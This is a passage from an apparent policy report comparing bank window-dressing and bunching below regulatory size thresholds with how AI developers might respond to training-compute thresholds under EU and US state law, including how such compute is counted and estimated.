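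A single position can also count toward several indicators. Suppose a bank borrows €10 billion overnight from a foreign bank and lends it to another foreign bank. The loan adds to its total exposures, its claims abroad and its assets held with financial firms, while the borrowing adds to its liabilities abroad and its liabilities to financial firms. Those five indicators make up 53% of the score. The bank can lower all five by letting both contracts lapse for one night, and it gives up only the small margin between the two interest rates.

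Banks can adjust repos in a similar way. A bank that borrows cash through one repo and lends it through another can let both expire before the reporting date and renew them afterwards. Customers who rely on the bank for cash bear part of the burden, because they have to find another lender on a night when many banks are lending less.

Reducing derivatives takes more coordination, because a bank has to find contracts that offset each other. Suppose Bank A pays Bank B 3% fixed interest on $100 million under one contract and receives 3% fixed interest from Bank B on $100 million under another with the same end date. The payments cancel out, yet the two contracts add $200 million to each bank's notional amount. Canceling both removes that $200 million and leaves neither bank better or worse off. Banks can do the same with loops of contracts that run through many banks, and specialized firms search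 for such loops in a process called compression. The canceled contracts don't come back, but the total recovers as the bank signs new ones in January, including any it put off in December.

The indicators that barely moved are harder to reduce for a short time. A bank's own bonds have fixed repayment dates, so it would have to buy them back early and later sell new ones. Assets without a market price have few buyers, and assets in custody belong to clients, who would have to agree to move them. Securities held for trading are easy to sell, but a bank that wants them back pays trading costs twice and risks a higher price. The estimated fall in these securities at G-SIBs was sizable but too variable to rule out chance.

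Garcia and colleagues suggest that year-end cuts to positions with financial firms limited the rise in banks' liquidity coverage ratio, which compares a bank's easily sold assets with the cash it could lose in a month of stress. In December, smaller EU banks raised this ratio by about 30 percentage points, while reporting banks, including G-SIBs, raised it by only about half as much. The evidence is weak, because G-SIBs raised theirs by about as much as the other reporting banks did, despite cutting their positions far more. G-SIBs were also well above the 100% minimum, with an average ratio of more than 140%.

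Some large banks have few positions of this kind. A bank that mostly lends to households and companies can't call in its mortgages at year-end, so its relative score tends to rise when its rivals cut their dealings with one another.

### Figures that cover a whole year

Payments, underwriting and trading volume together make up about 13% of the score. Each is a flow figure, added up over the whole year, so a bank that stopped underwriting for the last week of December would lower its underwriting figure by only about 2%. Moving a bond sale from December to January lowers this year's total but raises next year's, so a bank that postpones the same amount every December lowers its figure only in the first year. The same December cut to a stock figure, which is measured on a single date, lowers it every year.

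Garcia and colleagues expected little window-dressing in payments and underwriting, the two indicators they had to leave out, because neither depends on a year-end snapshot. Nobody has shown this with EU data, and the US data support it only weakly.

A flow figure can still influence what banks do. Migueis and Peirce found that underwriting grew more slowly at banks near thresholds. If the surcharge caused this, those banks did less underwriting over a long period, which is closer to what the Basel Committee wanted than a dip in December.

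### Why national surcharges had less effect

The surcharges that EU countries set for banks important to their own economies are harder for banks to lower. The countries use ten indicators similar to the Basel Committee's, but compare each bank with others in the same country. All the EU's G-SIBs are on these national lists, and most are so large at home that a December cut makes little difference. If a bank held 60% of its country's derivatives and cut its holdings by a quarter, it would still have 53% of the reduced total. National authorities then set the surcharge in a separate step.

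Garcia and colleagues found that nationally listed banks that were not G-SIBs behaved like comparable banks at year-end. Their scores differed by 0.3 basis points, which was indistinguishable from zero. This fits the idea that banks respond to thresholds they can reach, but it doesn't prove it, because these banks also had far fewer derivatives and short-term positions to cut. Comparing G-SIBs with and without a binding national surcharge is a fairer test, but the EU had too few G-SIBs for a conclusive result.

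### What averaging changes

Averaging weakens the incentive because a short cut affects only some of the dates that count:

fall in the averaged score = fall while the cut lasts × share of measured dates on which it is in place

The bank in the earlier example, with a score of 240, lowered its score by 11.7 points by cutting its derivatives by a quarter at the end of the year. Suppose it keeps them down for the last ten days of December.

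| How the regulator measures | Fall in score (points) | Resulting score | How long the cut must last to get below 230 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December only | 11.7 | 228.3 | One day |
| Average of 4 quarter-ends | 2.9 | 237.1 | All 4 quarter-ends |
| Average of 12 month-ends | 1.0 | 239.0 | 11 of 12 month-ends |
| Average of every day | 0.3 | 239.7 | More than 10 months |

With daily averages, the bank can get into the lower bucket only by holding fewer derivatives for most of the year. With quarter-end averages, it needs to shrink on only four days, which it knows in advance. Garcia and colleagues cite several studies, including one by Aldasoro, Ehlers and Eren (2019), in which large European banks already pull back from repo markets around reporting dates. A quarter-end average would therefore be based on unusually low figures, and shrinking four times a year could disrupt markets more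 often than shrinking once.

Evidence that averaging works in practice goes back to American banks in the late 1970s and 1980s. Allen and Saunders (1992), as summarized by Garcia and colleagues, showed that banks under tighter regulatory constraints were more likely to shrink their balance sheets around reporting dates. When regulators began to rely more on quarterly averages, much of the earlier window-dressing of capital ratios disappeared. This is encouraging because it shows banks abandoning the practice once it no longer helped them. But the evidence concerns capital ratios in one country before the G-SIB rules existed, and it compares one period with another, so other changes in banking could have contributed.

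### The Basel Committee's reform

On 7 March 2024 the Basel Committee opened a consultation on window-dressing. In *Global systemically important banks* (2024), it proposed that banks report and disclose their stock figures, but not their flow figures, as averages over the reporting year. According to Retail Banker International's *Big banks called out for window dressing their balance sheets*, the Committee preferred daily averages but also put forward month-end and quarter-end averages.

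On 7 June 2024, the derivatives association ISDA, the Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA) and the Institute of International Finance (IIF) responded to the Basel Committee's consultation. In their *Joint Response to BCBS G-SIB Window Dressing Consultation* (2024), the three groups said they did not think there was robust evidence of window-dressing, and presented their comments as help toward better data over the year. They also wanted the new framework to be a minimum standard, and asked countries to settle their own approach to averaging only after the Committee had finished.

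The Financial Services Forum made a similar complaint about evidence, and the same answers apply. In any case, averaging would also correct for the seasonal distortion that Torstensson and Welz described.

The main objection to daily figures is their cost. A bank that now calculates ten stock figures once a year would have to calculate each one about 250 times, once for every working day. Some figures require more than a balance-sheet total; to calculate its assets held with financial firms, for instance, a bank has to classify every borrower across all its subsidiaries. Auditors also check year-end accounts more closely than daily records, so more frequent figures may contain more errors.

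Regulators can reduce this reporting burden in several ways, and the consultation document published by the BIS (the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the Committee) included options for doing so. Averaging month-end figures takes about a twentieth as many calculations as averaging daily ones and, in the example above, removes over 90% of the gain. Regulators could also choose a few dates at random after the year is over, so that banks couldn't know when to shrink, although banks would still need records good enough to reconstruct their figures for any day.

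On 16 October 2026 the Basel Committee (2026) published its final amendments to address window-dressing, together with a consultation on a wider review of the G-SIB methodology. Under the older rules, a bank had to report once its total exposures passed €200 billion. Walker (2026) calculated in *Basel G-Sib rule change could spare 24 banks reporting* that a threshold of €350 billion could exempt 24 banks and cut the additional reporting pool by 60%. That would concentrate the cost of averaging on the largest banks, which have a surcharge to reduce.

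### The Federal Reserve's proposal

The Federal Reserve proposed its own changes before the Committee had finished. Its *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), published on 27 March 2026 and open for comment until 18 June, replaced a 2023 proposal. Large US banks already file the underlying data every quarter, but only the 31 December figures count toward the score. The Federal Reserve proposed annual averages for certain indicators that now depend on that date, citing banks' temporary year-end adjustments as a reason. Short-term borrowing in financial markets, which counts toward the method 2 score, is already measured as an average.

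A threshold is also easier to aim for under method 2 than under the Basel formula. For most indicators, method 2 multiplies the bank's own figure by a fixed coefficient, while the Basel formula divides it by a worldwide total. A US bank can therefore calculate its method 2 score without knowing its rivals' figures. But because the coefficients are fixed, inflation and economic growth raise scores even when a bank is no more important than before. The Federal Reserve proposed to reset the coefficients and then adjust them every year.

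The proposal would also reduce "cliff effects", the jumps in the surcharge between one band of scores and the next. Method 2 bands are 100 points wide, and each step adds half a percentage point to the surcharge. One remedy is narrower bands with smaller steps. If bands were 20 points wide and each step added 0.1 percentage points, a bank with $800 billion of risk-weighted assets that dropped just below a cutoff would see its capital requirement fall by $0.8 billion instead of $4 billion.

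On their own, though, narrower bands would spread the incentive across more banks more than they would reduce it. If scores are spread evenly, a bank that cuts its score by 12 points under the present system has a 12% chance of dropping into a lower band, which would save it 0.5% of its risk-weighted assets. With the narrower bands, it would have a 60% chance of saving 0.1%. The average saving is 0.06% in both cases. Banks would have less reason to cluster just below a cutoff, but those in the middle of today's wide bands, which now gain nothing from a small cut, could gain from one. Averaging makes a temporary cut less valuable, so the two changes work better together.

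Other parts of the Federal Reserve's proposal would change how the figures are defined. The current formula divides a bank's short-term borrowing by its risk-weighted assets. If those assets grow by 10% and the borrowing stays the same, the funding score falls by 9%, although the bank depends on lenders just as much. The Federal Reserve would use the amount of borrowing instead. It would also revise the definition of a financial institution, the treatment of exchange-traded funds and the way derivatives enter several indicators.

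The rule was not yet final on 1 December 2026, when EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) reported that the Federal Reserve was preparing to complete it, and that Michelle Bowman, its Vice Chair for Supervision, had told lawmakers this would help banks plan. The reform does more than tighten requirements. Six US banks face a higher surcharge under US rules than under the Basel formula, and the changes could narrow that gap, which is the widest on record, according to Walker (2026), in *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record*.

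### Supervisors' power to overrule the score

Averages make a score harder to distort, and supervisors can also refuse to accept a distorted score. Naylor and colleagues suggest that dips are weaker just above a threshold because supervisors might move a bank back up. This explanation depends on supervisors noticing the change. A bank that scores 235 for most of the year and 228 in December has to drop a bucket to gain anything, and the drop draws attention. A bank that was already in the lower bucket and shrinks to stay there gives its supervisor no such signal, because its bucket doesn't change.

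How much this threat deters banks depends on how supervisors use it. Garcia and colleagues observe that supervisors have mostly used their judgment to add banks to the G-SIB list, and rarely to move a listed bank to a higher bucket. The explanation is therefore more convincing at the 130 cutoff than at the higher ones, where most of the EU bucket changes occurred. Garcia and colleagues want supervisors to have clear power to move banks up a bucket. No study has tested whether the threat of being moved up changes what banks do in December.

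Supervisors also need quarterly or daily figures to justify overruling a bank's December score, because that score alone doesn't show the year-end drop and the recovery after it. But once they have those figures, averaging them into the score is simpler than arguing over each bank separately. Judgment is then most useful for changes that an average doesn't capture, such as a bank moving business into a form that no indicator covers.

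### What made a figure easy to adjust

Four properties help to explain why some indicators were easier to adjust than others: whether the figure is measured on one known date, whether the bank can quickly rebuild what it cuts, whether the cut costs the bank little, and whether the definition leaves room for choice.

| Figure | One known date? | Quick to rebuild? | Cheap to cut? | Loosely defined? | Clear extra fall at EU G-SIBs? |
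|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans and deposits between financial firms | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Over-the-counter derivatives | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Securities the bank has issued | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Assets with no observable market price | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Payments and underwriting | No | No | No | Partly | Not measured |

A known reporting date lets a bank time its cuts, but it is not enough by itself. Banks also report their issued bonds as of 31 December, and those did not fall. The figures that did fall were also quick to rebuild and cheap to cut. These two traits occur together in most of the bank data, so it is hard to say which matters more. If a figure is slow to rebuild, cutting it is a real reduction rather than window-dressing, and any cut is worthwhile only if it costs the bank less than it saves from the lower surcharge.

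The evidence that loosely defined figures are easier to adjust is mixed. Derivatives fit the pattern, because their notional amount includes contracts that cancel each other out. So do off-balance-sheet repos, which G-SIBs near a threshold kept at year-end in Bassi and colleagues' data. But assets without a market price, whose classification depends heavily on the bank's judgment, showed no extra fall, and Garcia and colleagues concluded that flexible accounting played only a limited role. A loose definition seems to matter most when a bank can keep its business in a form that the rule doesn't count, and less when it can only relabel an asset that its auditors will examine.

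## Would AI developers behave like banks near a threshold?

Some developers probably would, mainly those whose models would otherwise land slightly above a cutoff. They could not copy the G-SIBs' December dips, because a model's cumulative training compute never falls. A closer parallel is smaller American banks, which since 2010 have faced extra rules once their total assets pass a fixed limit. Many banks near those limits stayed below them, while banks far above had little reason to shrink. Public estimates of training compute are too rough to show whether AI developers are already doing something similar.

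### Why AI has no December dip

A developer that has used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model stays above the EU threshold of 10^25 for as long as it offers that model. It could instead release a copy saved before training reached 10^25 FLOP, but that copy would be less trained, so the reduction would be real rather than window-dressing.

To stay below the threshold, a developer has to plan for it when choosing the number of parameters and training tokens. A bank that window-dresses gives up only a few days' income, whereas the developer has to sell a weaker model for as long as that model is on the market. A bank under a fixed size limit is in a similar position, since it has to turn away business month after month.

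### How American banks responded to fixed limits

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main US banking reform after the financial crisis, set thresholds at $10 billion and $50 billion of total assets. A bank above $10 billion came under a new consumer regulator and a cap that roughly halved the fees it could charge shops for debit-card payments. It also had to run yearly stress tests, which estimate its losses in a severe recession. Above $50 billion, it faced stricter capital and liquidity requirements and had to plan how it would be wound down if it failed.

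In Liberty Street Economics' *Fear of $10 Billion* (2016), two New York Fed economists looked at banks with assets of $9 billion to $11 billion in the five years or so before and after the act, counting each bank once per quarter. Before the act, 48% of these observations were below $10 billion, about what an even spread would produce. Afterwards, 77% were. The distribution did not shift in the neighboring ranges, from $7 billion to $9 billion and from $11 billion to $13 billion. Banks just under $10 billion also crossed the limit less often. They went on to spend the next four quarters above it in 15% of cases before the act and 7% afterwards.

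A bank that stayed at $9.8 billion for three years appears twelve times in these figures, so the hundreds of observations are not all independent. But *Regulatory Thresholds and the Supply of Small Business Credit* (Dhasmana, 2026) later found the same pattern using a density test, which fits a smooth curve to the number of banks on each side of a threshold and checks whether the two curves meet. From 2006 to 2009, any gap between the curves was within the range of chance (p = 0.7). From 2012 to 2019, there were significantly more banks just below $10 billion than the curve above it would predict (p = 0.0002).

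Banks stayed below the Dodd–Frank size thresholds partly by growing more slowly. Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018), in *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, found that banks just below the thresholds expanded their assets and lending more slowly than other banks and charged higher rates on commercial loans. They interpreted the higher rates as a sign that a bank with little room left to grow wants each new loan to be worth the room it uses.

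In 2016 Liberty Street Economics could not find a pattern in either direction at $50 billion, because only a handful of banks were near that limit. *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2022) used more years of data and found bunching there. It found none at $20 billion or $40 billion, so banks were not simply drawn to round numbers.

The best evidence that the rules caused the bunching is that it moved when they changed. In 2019 regulators dropped the $50 billion threshold and introduced new ones at $100 billion, $250 billion and $700 billion. *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (Cleveland Fed, 2026) compares the years before and after the change, from 2016 to 2023. Bunching below $50 billion faded, and banks grew past that size about twice as often. New bunching appeared below $100 billion, with a weaker form below $250 billion. This difference makes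 sense because crossing $100 billion brings new kinds of requirements, while crossing $250 billion mostly tightens existing ones.

The samples of the largest banks are small. Five banks grew past $100 billion under the new rules, compared with four before, and only six were near enough to $700 billion to matter. Pandemic deposits and inflation also made banks larger in these years, but neither explains why bunching would fade at one limit and appear at two others.

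These banks seem to have stayed small all year, as an AI developer would have to. They are unlikely to have dipped below the limit only on reporting dates, as the G-SIBs do, because the Dodd-Frank rules measure size in several ways. The stress-test rule uses the average of four quarters, the card-fee cap uses the year-end figure, and the consumer regulator takes over supervision of a bank that has been above the limit for four quarters in a row. When Alvero and colleagues repeated their analysis with several of these definitions, the results hardly changed.

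Regulators may welcome banks that stay small, as with the G-SIB surcharge. The New York Fed economists quote Jeremy Stein, a former Federal Reserve governor, who compared capital requirements that rise with size to a progressive tax on being big. A $10 billion bank doesn't endanger the financial system, so keeping it from growing achieves little, but banks staying below higher limits could make the system safer.

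### How bunching reveals the cost of a rule

Regulators find it hard to learn what a rule costs because the firms that know have a reason to exaggerate. Alvero and colleagues inferred the cost from banks' behavior. A bank slightly above a limit can shrink to escape the rule, or stay at its preferred size and comply. It will shrink if the profit it would lose is smaller than the cost of complying. The two are equal for a bank of a certain size above the limit, and that size gives the cost of the rule.

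If S is the size that this borderline bank would choose without the rule, and L is the limit, then

cost of the rule, as a share of profit ≈ 1 − (1 + ln(S / L)) × (L / S)

where ln is the natural logarithm. With S at $11 billion and L at $10 billion, ln(S / L) is 0.095, and the cost comes to 1 − 1.095 × 0.909 = 0.4% of profit. The bank gives up 9% of its assets but less than half a percent of its profit, because the last loans a bank makes earn it very little. That explains why even a cheap rule can produce visible bunching.

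Nobody can directly observe what size a bank would have preferred without the limit, so Alvero and colleagues inferred it from the number of banks below the limit. Without a rule, bank sizes follow a smooth curve called a power law, in which the number of banks falls steadily as size increases. The more the number of banks just below the limit exceeds that curve, the larger some of them must have preferred to be. Alvero and colleagues adjusted the cost in their model until the model produced the same excess as the data for mid-2010 to mid-2018.

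They estimated that the rules that apply at $10 billion in assets cost a bank 0.41% of its yearly profit, and those at $50 billion cost a further 0.11%. For a bank with $50 billion in assets, the total is about $4.2 million a year, or the pay of 52 compliance officers. When Congress relaxed the rules in 2018, the estimated cost fell by about half at $10 billion and almost disappeared at $50 billion, although they had only one year of data. The method also correctly gave a cost of zero for the years before 2010.

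The industry's own figures are much higher. A survey by *Bank Director* magazine put the cost of Dodd-Frank at 9.9% of profit, and the American Action Forum, a think tank, put it at 1.8%. Alvero and colleagues suspect that banks inflate such numbers when they lobby for lighter rules. Cost estimates from AI developers deserve the same caution.

Still, 0.41% is probably too low for many banks. Liberty Street Economics cites a Federal Reserve study in which the cap on card fees alone cost banks above $10 billion in assets about $10 billion a year. For that to be 0.41% of their profits, they would have to earn about $2.4 trillion a year, roughly ten times the annual profits of the whole US banking industry in the 2010s. The estimate may be low partly because the biggest card issuers, which are nowhere near the limit, bear most of the loss, and partly because some banks wanted to shrink but could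 not do so quickly. Under this method, their failure to shrink would look like evidence that the rule cost them little.

Alvero and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which worked less well. They compared the legal, auditing and staff expenses of banks above and below $10 billion and found almost no difference, because the banks that would find the rules most expensive had already moved below the limit. A study comparing AI developers' compliance spending just above and just below 10^25 FLOP would have the same flaw.

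### What a developer would save and give up

A developer near a threshold faces the same choice as a bank, to comply or shrink. The table shows what it would sacrifice to stay below it, depending on how much compute it would otherwise have used. The third column uses the pace mentioned earlier, at which better algorithms are worth a doubling of compute every nine months. The last column applies the bank formula.

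| Preferred compute, as a multiple of the threshold | Cut needed | Months of algorithmic progress lost | Share of profit the rule would have to cost before a bank would shrink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% | 1 | 0.4% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 5 | 6% |
| 2 | 50% | 9 | 15% |
| 5 | 80% | 21 | 48% |
| 10 | 90% | 30 | 67% |
| 50 | 98% | 51 | 90% |

The last column is only a rough guide, because nobody has shown that a developer's profit depends on compute in the way a bank's profit depends on its assets. If users barely notice the difference between two models, as at the top of the table, the developer loses even less than the formula implies. If users all switch to the best model available, it loses far more. In either case, the loss grows so fast with distance from the threshold that only developers within about a factor of two of it are likely to consider staying below it.

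The leading developers are well outside that range in the EU. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, xAI's Grok 4 had the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. This is 50 times the EU threshold and five times the one in California and New York. To get below 10^25, xAI would have had to give up the equivalent of more than four years of improvement in algorithms. Rivals would have the improved algorithms too, so xAI would have stayed behind.

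The cost of complying also matters less to a large company. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the EU's duties cost $20 million a year, enough to employ 50 specialists at $400,000 each. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure from July to September 2026, or close to $40 billion a year at that rate. The duties would add about 0.05% to that.

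The same $20 million would be a larger burden for a small company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Epoch AI estimates that it took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. At that rate, a model at the EU threshold cost roughly $10 million to train in 2024. For a firm with one such model, a year of compliance at the assumed price would cost twice as much as the training run.

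An AI developer has the most to gain from keeping a model below the threshold when none of its models has been designated yet. After the first designation, the company still has to evaluate each new model, but it has already written its risk procedures and hired the people who run them. Banks cannot spread the cost of regulation this way, because the Dodd-Frank limits apply to the whole bank.

In the United States, the revenue test weakens the incentive further, because it exempts small developers from the heavier duties even if they pass 10^26 FLOP. Developers are therefore more likely to bunch by compute at the EU's threshold than at the American one.

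Developers are also under more pressure than banks to grow past a threshold. The banks studied by Alvero and colleagues grew by 7.7% in an average year, so a bank could stay below $10 billion for a year and give up little. The compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. If a developer stopped at 10^25 FLOP while its rivals kept to that trend, it would have a fifth of their compute after one year and a twenty-fifth after two. It could stay below the threshold for one model, but if it did so for several, it could no longer compete to build the best models.

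How much a developer gives up also depends on which compute it cuts. In an article written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a model that OpenAI probably built from GPT-4o by adding training in step-by-step reasoning. This extra training probably took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's first training stage. Yet scores rose from 48% to 77% on a test of graduate-level science questions and from 50% to 95% on hard mathematics problems. According to the article, using the same compute to extend the first stage would have made almost no difference.

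Some of that gain came from letting o1 think for longer before it answers, which uses no training compute. But the comparison suggests that a developer planning a training run of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP could trim the first stage, keep the reasoning training and lose very little. The top row of the table may therefore overstate the loss.

Unlike a bank at $10 billion, a developer can also keep its model out of the market where the rule applies. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, note that rules of this kind could make it less attractive to release the models they cover. A firm that withholds a model from Europe avoids the EU's duties without reducing its compute, so anyone looking for bunching would miss this avoidance.

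Designation may also benefit developers. Alvero and colleagues point out that their estimate is a net cost, since a bank that has to disclose more may find it cheaper to raise money. Some business customers might likewise prefer a model whose developer has to test it and report incidents. If enough of them did, developers near the threshold would have no reason to stay below it.

### What the public data show

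Epoch AI keeps the most detailed public record of training compute. By mid-2025 it had identified 33 models that it thought had reached 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that it believed were below that threshold but could not rule out. It gave a compute figure for 25 of the 33. Twelve of these were between 1.0 and 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and six were within 20% of the threshold, including Mistral Large and Huawei's Pangu Ultra.

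If developers had been avoiding the threshold, one would expect a gap just above it, and the list has none. This is weak evidence about the law's effect, because the list predates August 2025, when the EU's duties began to apply. Detecting bunching also requires comparing models on both sides of the threshold, and the list covers only one. Epoch AI was looking for models above 10^25, so it did not name the 22 uncertain ones in the list or count those that were clearly below.

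A proper test would need data on models both above and below the threshold, an estimate of how models would be distributed without the rule, a comparison over time, and compute figures accurate enough to place each model on the correct side.

### The expected distribution

Developers train many more small models than large ones, so an excess of models below a threshold isn't by itself evidence of bunching. The bank data have the same problem. The Cleveland Fed notes that almost three-quarters of the observations around $250 billion were below that figure even before regulators set a threshold there.

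Kumar and Manning studied how developers divided their total training compute between models of different sizes from 2017 to 2023. Models ten times as large received, as a group, between 8 and 12.6 times as much compute. If the ratio were exactly ten, any two size ranges with the same ratio between their upper and lower limits would contain the same number of models. For example, there would be as many models between 5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP as between 10^25 and 2 × 10^25.

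Over the whole span of 8 to 12.6, between 48% and 52% of these models would be below the line. A much higher share after August 2025 would be a sign of bunching. For comparison, the share of banks below $10 billion rose from 48% to 77%.

This baseline uses Epoch AI's list of notable models, which tends to leave out models far behind the leaders. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports that Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP but considered only 156 of them notable. A model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP today has about a fiftieth of Grok 4's compute and could easily be left off the list. Missing models below the threshold would make bunching look weaker than it is.

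### Before and after the rule

A before-and-after comparison is harder for AI than for banks because 10^25 went from a size only the most ambitious developers could reach in 2023 to a middling one by late 2026. Different kinds of company built the models near the threshold in the two periods, and that alone could change how those models are distributed.

Researchers could deal with this by studying other cutoffs over the same years, as Alvero and colleagues did at $20 billion and $40 billion. If models began to cluster below 10^25 but not below 3 × 10^24 or 4 × 10^25, industry growth would be an unlikely cause. Models that developers never offered in Europe would be another useful comparison, because the EU's duties do not apply to them.

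The starting date is also uncertain. Negotiators had settled on the 10^25 figure by December 2023, so a developer planning a model in 2024 could take it into account. Dhasmana left out the years right around the Dodd-Frank Act for a similar reason. Leaving out everything from the end of 2023 to August 2025 would remove most of the early models above the EU threshold, and so most of the "before" group.

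### When the estimates are wrong by a factor of two

Many developers don't publish their training compute, so Epoch AI often has to estimate it from a model's benchmark scores. It tested this method on models whose true figures are known and found that the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. One of these models was Qwen-2.5 72B, which Alibaba trained with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP. The method estimated 1.5 × 10^25, which would wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold.

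Whether a model is put on the list can depend on judgment, as it did for Inflection-2.5. Its developer said the model used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. But Inflection-2.5 performed better than its predecessor, which had used 10^25 FLOP, so Epoch AI assumed it had used at least that much and put it on the list.

Errors of this size can hide bunching. Suppose ten developers deliberately stop at 9 × 10^24 FLOP. If the estimates are too high as often as they are too low, and are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, each model has about a 46% chance of appearing above the 10^25 threshold. A researcher would probably see five or six models below the threshold and four or five above it, and conclude that nobody was avoiding it.

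More recent data would not solve the problem. Epoch AI was still updating its wider database in November 2026, but even the figures it labels "confident" may be wrong by a factor of three, and those it labels "speculative" by a factor of thirty. Researchers could restrict the test to models whose developers publish parameter and training token counts, but those developers may have the least to hide. A regulator with the power to demand figures from developers on both sides of the threshold could run a much better test than any outsider.

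### How many models would be enough

With exact figures, the test would need few models. If half of 20 models within a factor of two of the threshold would be below it without a rule, at least 15 would have to be below it for the result to be statistically significant by the usual standard. If developers bunched as strongly as banks did at $10 billion, with 77% below the line, a sample of 20 would meet that standard about 70% of the time.

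There may soon be enough models. Kumar and Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models will have passed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will have passed 10^26. Their middle estimates, 165 and 81, leave about 84 models between the two levels. About 28 of these already existed in April 2025. If the other 56 are spread evenly on a log scale, about 17 of them will be within a factor of two above the EU's threshold, and a similar number of models will be within a factor of two below it.

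The American threshold will take longer to test. The first model in Epoch AI's data above 10^26 was Grok-3, in February 2025, and Epoch AI expected around 30 such models by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80. California's law has applied only since January 2026. Researchers who looked for bunching now would have too few models near the threshold to draw a conclusion, just as New York Fed economists in 2016 had too few banks near the $50 billion limit.

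### Other reasons to train with less compute

Models could bunch below a threshold even if developers weren't trying to avoid it. Developers may run out of money or chips at about the same point, particularly if they rent similar computing clusters for similar periods. Smaller models are also faster and cheaper to run, which matters more as the number of users grows. A company that expects to answer billions of questions may prefer a model that costs half as much per answer to one that is slightly more accurate.

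A developer may also choose a smaller model because it gains more from reasoning training than from a larger first stage. It could then use less total compute without having considered the law. Epoch AI concluded in a 2025 analysis that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, released earlier that year, because it could improve a smaller model faster with further training after the first stage.

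When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it had no duty at 10^26 FLOP to avoid, because President Biden's reporting rule was gone and California had not yet enacted SB 53. But a regulator could easily have misread the choice to train GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 as an attempt to stay below the American threshold. Epoch AI estimates from benchmark scores that GPT-4.5 used 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and with the usual error, the true figure could be above or below 10^26.

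## Can a developer split a training run or underreport its compute?

Splitting a training run does not lower its total under the EU or US state laws, which count all the compute a developer puts into one model, however many stages or data centers it uses. Underreporting is the greater weakness, because developers calculate their own totals and regulators do not routinely see the underlying records. A developer would struggle to hide a large understatement, but near a threshold, even honest estimates of the same run can fall on either side.

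The EU's counting rules are in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). They do not bind developers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the AI Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. In May 2026, the Commission's website still offered the July 2025 version.

### One model trained in stages

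Suppose a developer trains a model in three stages of 4 × 10^24 FLOP, each starting from the parameters that the previous one produced. Then

3 × (4 × 10^24) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The total is 20% above the EU threshold, although each stage alone reaches only 40% of it. A rule applied to each stage separately would never cover this model.

The AI Act avoids this by counting the cumulative compute used for training. The European Commission's guidelines treat a model as beginning with its large pre-training run, the long first stage in which it learns from broad data. Everything the provider later does to the model, or has someone else do on its behalf, belongs to the same model, even after release, so giving each stage a new name or version number would make no difference.

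California and New York also count the same developer's later training, including reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), so three stages of 4 × 10^25 operations each would take a model past 10^26. Unlike the EU guidelines, the state definitions do not mention work done on the developer's behalf, so it is less clear whether a stage carried out by a contractor counts.

Developers can also train several models side by side and merge them, for example by averaging their parameters. The Commission wants developers to count the compute behind all the merged parameters, so three models of 4 × 10^24 again make 1.2 × 10^25. In *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a report for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, outside experts Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) suggest counting only the largest original model when a developer uses existing models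 as the starting point for a new one. The same three models would then count as 4 × 10^24. They acknowledge that developers could hide compute this way by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. The Commission's sum prevents that, but it can overstate what the merged model can do, because merging two models does not double their capabilities.

When a service passes each question to one of several separate models, no new set of parameters exists, so Erben and colleagues would not add the models' compute together. They argue that a group of models rarely has abilities that none of its members has.

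### One run in several places

Neither the EU guidelines nor the state definitions mention where the chips are or who owns them. If a developer uses 6 × 10^24 FLOP in one cloud company's data center and 6 × 10^24 in another's to train one model, the training compute is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer may split the run for ordinary reasons, such as a shortage of chips in any one place.

Spreading the work does change what outsiders can see. Each cloud company in this example has records of only half the run, and neither half reaches 10^25. If cloud companies had to report every customer above that limit, neither would report this one. Dividing work so that no part reaches a reporting limit is called compute structuring, after structuring, the practice of splitting a large bank deposit to avoid anti-money-laundering checks.

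This is mostly a problem for future rules, because the EU and state AI laws place duties on developers rather than cloud companies. It matters because Heim and Koessler, among others, see cloud records as one of the main ways to check a developer's figures.

### Two ways to estimate the total

A developer can calculate training compute from the model's architecture or from the hardware it used. The architecture method uses the formula introduced earlier, six operations per parameter per token, which is a good approximation. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues find that the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%.

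The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × rated speed × utilization

Utilization is the share of their rated speed that the chips achieve. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. Take 10,000 chips, each rated at 10^15 operations per second, that run for 60 days, or 5.18 million seconds. At 40% utilization they perform

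10^4 × (5.18 × 10^6) × 10^15 × 0.40 ≈ 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP

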